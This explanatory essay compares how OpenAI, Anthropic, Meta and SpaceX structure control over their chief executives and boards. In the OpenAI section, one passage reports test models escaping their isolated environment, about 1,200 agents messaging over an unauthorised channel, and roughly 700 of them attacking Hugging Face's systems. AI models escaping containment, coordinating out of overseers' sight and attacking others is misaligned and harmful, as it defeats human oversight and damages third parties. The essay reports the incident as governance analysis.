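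OpenAI's directors must disregard the effect on the share price when they decide a matter of "safety and security", but they must weigh it in other decisions, such as dismissing a chief executive for missing a sales target. Dismissing one who concealed a failed safety test might count as a safety matter. It is unclear which rule would apply if directors no longer believed the chief executive, which was the old board's complaint in 2023, because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

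The Foundation's directors do not have this problem, because their duty is to the mission in every decision. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The Foundation no longer employs the chief executive, but the same reasoning should apply to its choice of company directors.

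### Halting a model and dismissing a leader

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures without changing the company's leadership. It can even halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval. Its chair, Kolter, cannot be a company director, but he may attend the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get.

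Kolter told the court in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had objected. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real authority, although OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened.

Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. It doesn't require a two-thirds vote of the company's board or a successor. If the committee is wrong, the company can release the model a month later, having lost some revenue. Employees who disagree still have the same boss and equity, so they have little reason to threaten to resign.

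The smaller step also achieves less, because the chief executive remains in place, decides what to train next and influences what the committee is told. If the committee stopped trusting that information, it could keep asking for delays, but it could not replace the chief executive unless its members persuaded enough of their fellow directors on the Foundation's board.

A power over releases is also poorly suited to dangers that arise before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The committee's responsibilities include model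 development, so it could have demanded tighter controls on testing, but only if it knew about the problem. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents communicating in May, and on 27 June responders who had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Critics say this makes the Foundation's control largely nominal, because directors who have approved a decision at the company are unlikely to overrule it on behalf of the Foundation. *Not For Private Gain* argued that if directors with both roles are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" and would mostly strengthen the directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft.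 The special voting rights originally had a similar purpose in February 2025, when the concern was Musk.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The events of 2023 lend this some support, because the directors complained at the time that they depended on Altman for information. A separate Foundation board that never attended company meetings would depend on the company even more. It might also be slow to act, or might dismiss a chief executive with incomplete information.

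The reply explains why some directors should sit on both boards, but it is a less convincing reason for nearly all of them to do so. Kolter attends the company's meetings but votes only at the Foundation, which gives him the information without the divided loyalty. OpenAI could give several more directors the same arrangement. The attorneys general required annual training for directors with two roles, which may help them remember which duty applies, but the same people still hold both roles.

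The two states' conditions on this point differ slightly. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board by late October 2026. California wanted at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone.

Christiano's appointment, which the OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September, satisfies Delaware's condition if he stays off the company's board. Whether it satisfies California's depends on what "current" means. If it means already serving in October 2025, one of the directors who sit on both boards would still have had to give up a company seat. If it means serving when the deadline arrived, Christiano's appointment is enough.

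Christiano is not an obvious ally of management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also joined the safety committee under Kolter, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

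Two votes out of eleven can decide whether Altman is removed only if the other directors are divided, which is when a dismissal is most likely to come up.

### The first year under the new rules

Not For Private Gain's assessment of September 2026, written before Christiano joined, went through twenty of OpenAI's commitments:

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
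| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The five items rated compliant included the Foundation's control through Class N stock. The three potential failures concerned the mission-only rule, the independence of the company's directors, and the staff and resources that the company must give the Foundation. "Presumed" usually meant that there was no public evidence either way, so the table reflects OpenAI's secrecy as much as its conduct.

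Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, the assessment rated the mission-only rule potentially noncompliant mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. A serious accident is a reason to ask what the directors considered, but it does not prove they put profit first, since people who care only about safety can also make serious mistakes.

The criticism about staff is stronger. Nearly a year after the restructuring, the Foundation had no chief executive. It had hired people to make grants but, as far as the campaign could tell, nobody to help it oversee the company. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation had no supervisory role. Still,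 a board without its own staff will struggle to gather evidence against a chief executive unless the chief executive's subordinates supply it, as they did in 2023.

### What a stock market listing could change

Selling new shares in a listing would further reduce the Foundation's 26% stake but wouldn't change its Class N rights, as long as the new shares carried no vote on electing directors. If investors insisted on such a vote, the Foundation would have to approve it and give California 21 days' notice before its own rights were reduced. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

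If OpenAI went public, it would presumably count as a controlled company, because one holder would elect all its directors. Controlled companies are exempt from some stock exchange rules on independent directors, but the exemption would make little difference because the California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI to have a majority-independent board and independent committees.

The stockholders' own power to remove directors might become harder to use. A two-thirds vote is hard to assemble when shares are scattered among thousands of funds and individuals, many of whom don't vote. But activist investors could buy shares, publicise their complaints and threaten a campaign against particular directors, which they can't easily do at a private company.

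Listing would also change the pressure from employees, who in 2023 risked losing a single arranged sale of their equity. Employees with listed shares can usually sell on any trading day once the initial restrictions end, so they would depend less on one deal. But they would also see within minutes of the announcement how much the chief executive's dismissal had cost them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

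The most certain change is that OpenAI would have to publish its charter and bylaws with its prospectus and identify its independent directors. Outsiders could then check the two-thirds rule themselves instead of relying on an expert witness's account.

### Departures, and Brockman as a possible successor

Several senior people left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its head of safety systems announced his departure in July, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August. *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*, a Romanian business report from Capital, presented her exit as part of a chain of departures that put more pressure on Altman. Executives leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, so these exits alone do not show that the board was losing confidence in him.

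In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was increasingly well placed to take over if Altman left or the board pushed him out. *OpenAI Is Shopping Around a Replacement for Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the reporting. One unnamed venture capitalist said "Sam is not trusted" and that the company needed a new face. An investor close to OpenAI's leadership said it needed "founder energy". Altman had said in June that he was "zero percent" excited about running a public company.

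Tangermann's headline overstates the evidence in the article, which describes no search by the directors and whose harshest remarks come from anonymous investors with unknown interests. Some of the newspaper's sources thought the two men worked well together, with Altman supplying the vision and Brockman carrying it out. Brockman has had enemies inside the company too. Some sources described his August 2024 sabbatical as an attempt by these opponents to unseat him, in which Julia Villagra, then head of human resources, seemingly took part.

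A credible successor could matter more than any of the voting rules. In November 2023 neither of the board's two interim chief executives could persuade the staff to stay. Employees might well stay for Brockman, a co-founder who already runs products and computing, and investors who want a new leader might support the change. But Brockman would have to agree, and in 2023 he resigned the same day the board dismissed Altman.

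## Anthropic: a vote divided among founders, a trust and employees

Anthropic makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of seven co-founders and owns only a small part of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders hold about 240 million shares each. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so each co-founder owns roughly 1.4% and all seven together own about a tenth.

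KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion shortly before the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. At that valuation, a 1.4% stake would be worth $21 billion, but with one vote per share it would carry very few votes. A handful of large funds could then outvote all seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Anthropic dealt with this in 2023 by giving a group of outsiders the right to elect directors, and in 2026 by giving the founders a majority in almost every other vote.

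### The trust of 2023

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The company argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this status allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect some of the directors.

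Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, explain that the trust is a "purpose trust". It has only a purpose, which mirrors the company's own, instead of the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic can therefore enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

The trust initially elected one of the board's five directors. It was due to gain a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which first appeared on the blog AI Lab Watch. Fundraising could also trigger these increases, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a milestone of $6 billion. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust elects four of them.

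Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, who serve one-year terms, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Amodei therefore has a say, but no vote, in who becomes a trustee, and the trustees choose most of the board that can dismiss him.

In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz commented that the trust still looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in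 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). None of the four is known for AI research, but experience of running institutions may be more useful for deciding whether to remove a chief executive.

### The old worry: investors could undo it

Critics doubted from early on that the trust could act against the wishes of Anthropic's stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details.

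Morley and colleagues had outlined three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could amend it together. Until the trust gained its majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also do so. The third, controversial route allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders and said the required supermajority would rise over time.

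It is hard to establish how high the threshold rose. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, a fact-checking entry produced by a language model, gives it as 85% of the voting power from November 2025, or alternatively a formula involving 75% of certain stock held by the founders. loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, later read the charter as amended in September 2026 and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

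The trust was never powerless, because it elects directors. Others could take that power away, but collecting 85% of the votes takes time and attracts attention, and the directors could act in the meantime. The critics were right that outsiders could not judge how hard it was to override the trust.

### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that without such a class, the founders' combined stake would have given them little say once the company had public shareholders.

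The company filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg adds some of the holders' names:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on money | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
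| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the remaining directors |
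| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

(Despite the shared letter, Anthropic's Class N is the opposite of OpenAI's, which elects the directors.)

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. It always has as many as it needs to make up 50.1% of the total. If everyone else has *V* votes between them, it casts

(0.501 / 0.499) × *V*,

or about 1.004 votes for each of theirs. With 15 billion Class A votes outstanding, the Class F share would cast about 15.06 billion. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would cast about 16.06 billion, and the founders would still have 50.1%. The same thing happens when Amazon or Google sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer. The shares turn into Class A and gain votes, but only at the expense of other Class A holders.

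An ordinary founders' class with ten votes per share would have worked at first. If the founders hold a tenth of the shares and every share can vote, it would give them about 53% of the votes. But once they had given away 80% of their stock, they would have 2% of the company and only about 17% of the votes. The single share separates their votes from their wealth almost completely. Lichtenberg writes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say.

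Investors bought the stock even though the prospectus says Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". This kind of control hasn't obviously been bad for shareholders, judging by figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have done about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class have done 2.4 points worse. But strong companies can demand better terms from investors, so the figures don't show that founder control caused the higher returns.

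### Who elects which director

Holders of Class A and Class F shares vote together to elect three of the seven directors. The Founder LLC has 50.1% of that vote, so it can fill all three seats. Dario Amodei has one, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has another and chairs the board. The third director was listed as still to be named in an early copy of the filing, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report.

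Before the listing, the third seat belonged to the outside investors who held voting preferred stock, and Yasmin Razavi filled it. Those investors have therefore lost the only director they could choose.

The trust elects the other four. In October 2026 the directors it had elected were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. loops worked out by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

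Unfortunately, the trust did not have its majority on the board while Anthropic prepared the founders' special share, the largest change to the company's governance since 2023. The trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, though those three may well have supported the plan.

According to another Reuters report, carried by KSL, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. OpenAI's agreement with California rules out such an appointment.

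### Counting votes against Dario Amodei

Under Delaware's default rules, four of Anthropic's seven directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. If the company's bylaws follow those rules, the count depends mainly on who is missing:

| Directors in office | Votes needed if all attend | The trust's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | Four, so they can dismiss him alone |
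| Six, with one of the trust's seats empty | Four | Three, so they need one more vote |
| Six, with one of the founders' seats empty | Four | Four, so they can dismiss him alone |

On a full board, the trust's four directors can dismiss Amodei even if he, his sister and the remaining director all vote against it. That would take all four votes, but if one of the four refused, the trustees could generally replace that director and the board could vote again.

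Unlike Alder, the invented founder with 51% of the votes, the founders cannot reverse such a vote, because their 50.1% gives them no control over the trust's four seats. Even if they replaced all three of their own directors, they would still lose by four votes to three.

With one of the trust's seats empty, the same split would produce a three-to-three tie, and the motion would fail. The trust's directors would have to win over the third founder-elected director or wait for the trustees to fill the seat. They couldn't meet alone to pass the motion, because three directors are not a quorum. The trustees could fill the seat in a day if they had a candidate ready, but Amodei would probably notice if they had to look for one.

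According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. He would clearly have a conflict in a vote on his own removal, but he wouldn't need the tie-break there because a tie would already keep him in office.

The rule could still help him in the votes around a dismissal. If the directors split equally on whether to adjourn the meeting, a casting vote could end it before anyone proposed dismissing him. (Salamone's side used its majority to do this at Westech.) His opponents would reply that the conflict covers the adjournment too, and a court might have to decide. Coverage of the prospectus doesn't mention the tie-break, so it is unclear whether the charter that took effect at the listing kept it. The tie-break would make no difference on a full board with everyone voting.

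If dismissed as chief executive, Amodei would stay on the board, because the trust's directors can't remove a director whom other stockholders elected. He would probably also keep his vote in the Founder LLC. The directors who had dismissed him would have to work with him and his sister while looking for a successor.

Amodei's co-founders have less power over his job than the trust does. Any four of the seven can direct the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so four who had turned against Amodei could remove him from the board. But the founders elect only three directors, and dismissing him as chief executive takes four votes, so they would need at least one of the trust's directors to agree.

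### How founders and employees might overrule the trust

Mowshowitz instead concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Employees have a say through Class E. The prospectus's cover page describes the class's vote only as covering "certain limited matters", which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls "specified protections". If Mowshowitz is right, reducing the trust's powers most likely requires both a general stockholder vote, which the founders control, and a separate employee vote.

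Suppose that the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and nearly everyone at the company wanted him back. The founders and employees could then try to:

1. Vote to remove the trust's right to elect a majority of the board.
2. Use the Class F share to elect new directors to the seats that the trust had lost.
3. Have the new board reinstate him.

At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no vote and got their way by threatening to leave. Class E may let Anthropic's employees reach the same result by voting, without risking their jobs. Many would find that easier than signing a letter of resignation. A vote might also reflect their views better, because it would depend less on whether they expected their colleagues to leave.

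The override may be hard to start. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment ordinarily begins with a board resolution, and the trust's directors would control the board. They would be unlikely to propose an amendment abolishing their own majority. The override would work against them only if Anthropic's governing documents let stockholders start it themselves, as the 2023 failsafe apparently did. A listed company also usually needs weeks to organise a stockholder vote, whereas Altman returned to OpenAI in under five days.

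Whatever the exact procedure, the founders' share has changed the old worry that investors could get rid of the trust. If the earlier 85% threshold still applied and counted the Class F share, investors would need the founders' support, because everyone else together would have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes on top of their own. This protects the trust from investors but not from the founders, whose chief executive it is supposed to be able to remove.

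*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes changing the structure as "wickedly tricky" because several parties must agree. That fits Mowshowitz's reading, but a company's founders and employees are the parties most likely to agree with each other, especially in a crisis.

### The Founder LLC

The seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six to vote with him, so his sister's support alone is not enough. Reuters presented this as spreading power across a close-knit group rather than concentrating it in the chief executive. The seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so having to persuade three colleagues has probably not constrained him much so far.

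If a majority of the members can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. For example, if one candidate gets 60% of the Class A votes, that candidate also gets 60% of the Class F votes and wins. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided. This gives members a reason to compromise, since a faction can't impose its own choice by blocking agreement.

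According to Ya Libnan, a member can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock would leave each of them with about 48 million shares. If the 98% figure is correct, a founder could give up that much of their stock, keep about 4.8 million shares and remain a member, so the pledge does not endanger anyone's membership.

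Expulsion is harder to assess, because the reports on the filing don't define "cause" or say who decides whether it exists. If the other members decide, four founders could use expulsion to remove rivals. If the company's board decides, the trust's directors could use it against the founders. Either way, a loss of confidence like the one that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman would probably not be enough, since "cause" in such documents usually means serious misconduct.

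Brockman gave up no stockholder votes when he resigned from OpenAI in November 2023, but Anthropic's co-founders would lose their places in the LLC if they resigned in a similar dispute. If five of them left, only two would remain, and the Class F share would lapse after 90 days. A mass resignation could therefore shift the founders' majority to the public shareholders and strengthen the trust.

Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that each founder may rank successors and keep the list confidential. Shareholders can't know in advance who would take over a seventh of the controlling vote if a founder died, or check whether the successor would be independent of Amodei.

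Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, is not a member. A footnote in the prospectus calls him "often referred to as a co-founder" but says he will have no part in directing the Class F vote. A spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder and that his role had not changed. The filing's other references to co-founders don't include Mann, so he presumably receives Class E stock like the rest of the staff. In a dispute over the trust, he might therefore vote with other employees instead of with the co-founders who direct the Class F vote.

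### After the founders

Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Ya Libnan puts the threshold at two or fewer "co-founders or their successors". If successors count, the share could outlast all seven founders, which would fit Mowshowitz's word "indefinitely".

As the group shrinks, fewer people are needed to direct its share of the vote. It takes four when the group has seven members, but only two when it has three. Two founders could then control 50.1% of the general vote while owning almost none of the company.

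When the Class F share ends, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not. KSL reports that the board will also become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Boards adopted this structure to slow hostile takeovers, and most large American companies have since given it up. Anthropic's long-standing worry about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands helps explain why it chose it.

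Seven directors would divide into two groups of two and one of three. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share could elect at most three directors, which might take up to three years. The trust's four directors would remain, because Class T has no expiry date. Even if Class T had also ended, the buyer would need to win two annual elections to get four seats.

At that point, the chief executive's co-founders would no longer hold a majority of the general vote. The trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the trustees who choose those directors also choose each other. The chief executive's position would be much like that of Cole, the invented nonprofit leader, except that the self-electing body would be one level above the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

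Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone who did not share its mission gained control of the Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose, according to KSL. That duty is hard to enforce, because only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance competing interests. A hostile holder of the Class T stock could also choose the directors who interpret that duty.

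### Relying on seven founders and five trustees

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. For example, the filing says the company decided not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities.

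These choices count in the founders' favour because they probably reduced the company's revenue. But the founders made them before they had 50.1% of the vote, so private investors evidently tolerated some restraint. The founders may need more protection in a listed company, where a bad quarter is public and funds can campaign against directors, though nobody can yet tell how much more.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust was among the most interesting governance experiments he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Their independence is the greater concern in a dispute over the chief executive, because a trustee whom Amodei's colleagues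 picked may have excellent judgment about AI and still find it awkward to move against him.

The trustees also have few ways to act short of changing the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right if the trust stops decisions only through the directors it elects. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release without removing the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees can advise, and under the 2023 design they receive advance notice of some important decisions. If the company ignores them, they have to rely on the directors they elected, whose strongest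 sanction is dismissing the chief executive.

The trustees would also need evidence. The 2023 agreement gives them a broad right to request information from the company. The company may refuse if answering would expose customers' secrets or be unreasonably expensive. The trustees also have to know what to ask for, and they rely on the company's managers for the answers.

In November 2026 Frazier discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies companies with unequal voting rights. One of their questions was what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). Anthropic's structure protects that commitment well against pressure from outside investors, but less well against founders who change their minds. Even after giving away 80% of their stock, each founder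 would have about $4 billion in Anthropic shares at the valuation expected before the listing. The trust is the only body that could lawfully replace the founders as managers against their will, and they may be able to overrule it with their employees' help.

loops wanted Anthropic to publish two documents before the listing: the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed. The prospectus has since disclosed how the Class F share works, when it ends, what happens to the board afterwards and how little the trustees can do directly. Those are substantial disclosures, and the critics of 2023 had none of them. The accounts of the filing still leave the full terms of both agreements unclear. The voting agreement could turn out to be the more important one, because it may commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way. If it does, the trustees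 may not be free to choose the four directors whose votes they would need to dismiss Amodei.

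## Meta, SpaceX and Google: labs inside companies whose founders hold the votes

Three of the main rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of much larger companies. Meta develops its own AI models, SpaceX owns xAI, and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind. In each company, one or two founders hold more than half the votes. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling founder is also the chief executive, while the head of Google DeepMind is an employee with no significant vote.

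### Meta: a dismissal the founder could reverse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, controlled 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The public owns Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Zuckerberg owns almost all the Class B shares, which have ten. His 341.8 million Class B shares make up about 13.5% of the company. They normally turn into Class A shares when he sells them, so he loses votes with each sale. He could still sell about 110 million, nearly a third of his stock, before losing his majority.

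Meta's board has the legal power to dismiss Zuckerberg. The bylaws filed with Meta's *Form 8-K* (2021) let the board remove any officer with or without cause. Meta rewrote its bylaws in September 2024, but the summary in its *Form 8-K* (2024) mentions no change to that rule. The 2021 version also lets the lead independent director call a board meeting with 24 hours' notice, and seven of the twelve directors could vote Zuckerberg out there. All eleven directors besides Zuckerberg count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, although six of them help run companies that buy advertising from Meta.

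Like Alder, Zuckerberg could replace the board and reverse the decision that evening. As long as Class B holds most of the votes, Meta's charter lets stockholders act by written consent and does not require a reason for removing a director.

Zuckerberg can't remove every director so easily. Because of a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American privacy rules, Meta's charter protects members of the board's privacy committee. Removing one of them over good-faith work on that committee takes two-thirds of the votes, about six percentage points more than Zuckerberg holds. But the committee has only three members, so he could replace the other eight directors and, with his own vote, win any later board vote by nine to three.

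Directors who wanted Zuckerberg's dismissal to last would have to weaken his voting power before he used it. Meta's charter lets the board issue up to 100 million preferred shares and decide how many votes they carry, without the common stockholders' approval. If the board sold preferred shares with enough votes to a friendly investor, Zuckerberg would lose his majority.

CBS's directors tried something similar in 2018 against the Redstone family's holding company, which had about 80% of the votes. They approved a dividend of voting shares that would have cut the company's voting power to below 20%, but the two sides settled before a court decided whether the dividend was valid. Delaware's courts are suspicious of stock issued mainly to take control away from a majority holder, and Nasdaq also restricts it. Meta's directors were elected by Zuckerberg's votes and are very unlikely to try this.

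Meta's board can't put much pressure on Zuckerberg through his pay either. He takes a salary of $1 a year, with no bonus and no new stock, and he already has so many shares that the board has little to withhold. OpenAI's board also has little to withhold from Sam Altman, in his case because he has no shares in the company.

### What Meta's other stockholders voted for

In May 2026 the investment firm NorthStar asked Meta's stockholders to support a move to one vote per share and suggested phasing it in over about seven years. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the official count. *Meta AGM Results* recalculates it without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he voted all of them as the board recommended.

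| Vote | Support overall | Support without Zuckerberg's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Move to one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results for each class of stock | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |
| Re-elect John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

All three proposals failed, and both directors kept their seats. The low vote for Elkann may have to do with his attendance, since he was one of two directors who had missed more than a quarter of their meetings.

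Outside shareholders cast nearly four-fifths of their votes to keep Zuckerberg on the board and more than four-fifths to end his control of it. Most of these investors evidently don't want a new leader now, but would like to be able to replace Zuckerberg if he did badly.

Meta's independent stockholders have also failed with milder requests. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Independent Board Chair* (2024) reports that a majority of them had voted three times to split the jobs of chair and chief executive, and that Zuckerberg's shares defeated the proposal each time.

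### SpaceX: a chief executive whom the board cannot dismiss

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI lab xAI shortly after xAI merged with the social network X, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chair.

SpaceX also has Class A shares with one vote and Class B shares with ten. investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reports that Musk owned 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B before the public offering. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus, puts his share of the votes at about 82.4% after the offering, at $135 per share.

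Musk has a stronger legal position than Zuckerberg, only partly because he holds a larger percentage of the votes. Under SpaceX's charter, only a vote of the Class B stockholders can remove him as chief executive, as chair or from the board, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's directors therefore cannot dismiss him, whereas Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could then respond. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* reports that Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the clause "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive.

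John Gorman tried and failed to use a bylaw to take the power to remove the chief executive away from Westech's board. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, has instead used its charter to give that power to a single class of shares, which Musk dominates.

The clause could also outlast Musk's majority of the total vote. Class B elects most of the board, and he owns nearly fifteen times as many Class B shares as all other holders combined. If the shares he sold converted to Class A, as they do at Meta, he could sell nine-tenths of his Class B shares and still outvote the rest of the class.

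Musk asked for less control of Tesla than he has at SpaceX. On a call with investors in October 2025, he said he wanted enough votes to have a strong influence over Tesla, but not so many that he couldn't be fired if he went insane. He was arguing for a larger stake at the time, so he had reason to sound moderate, but the limit he described is sensible. SpaceX's charter doesn't include it, so if Musk went insane, only he, or whoever a court appointed to vote his shares, could remove him.

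### Where SpaceX's stockholders may sue

A stockholder who can't outvote a founder may still be able to sue, but SpaceX has made that harder as well. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) describes the rules as among the most comprehensive that a major company has adopted on going public. They work roughly as follows:

1. A claim goes to the Texas Business Court if that court can hear it, and otherwise to private arbitration.
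2. Each stockholder must bring the claim alone, because the rules bar class actions and combining similar cases.
3. No jury hears the claim.

The ban on class actions probably matters most. If an unfair deal costs 100,000 small investors $2,000 each, they lose $200 million in total, but no single investor will pay a lawyer to recover $2,000. SpaceX's prospectus warns that the rules may raise costs and discourage lawsuits against its directors and officers.

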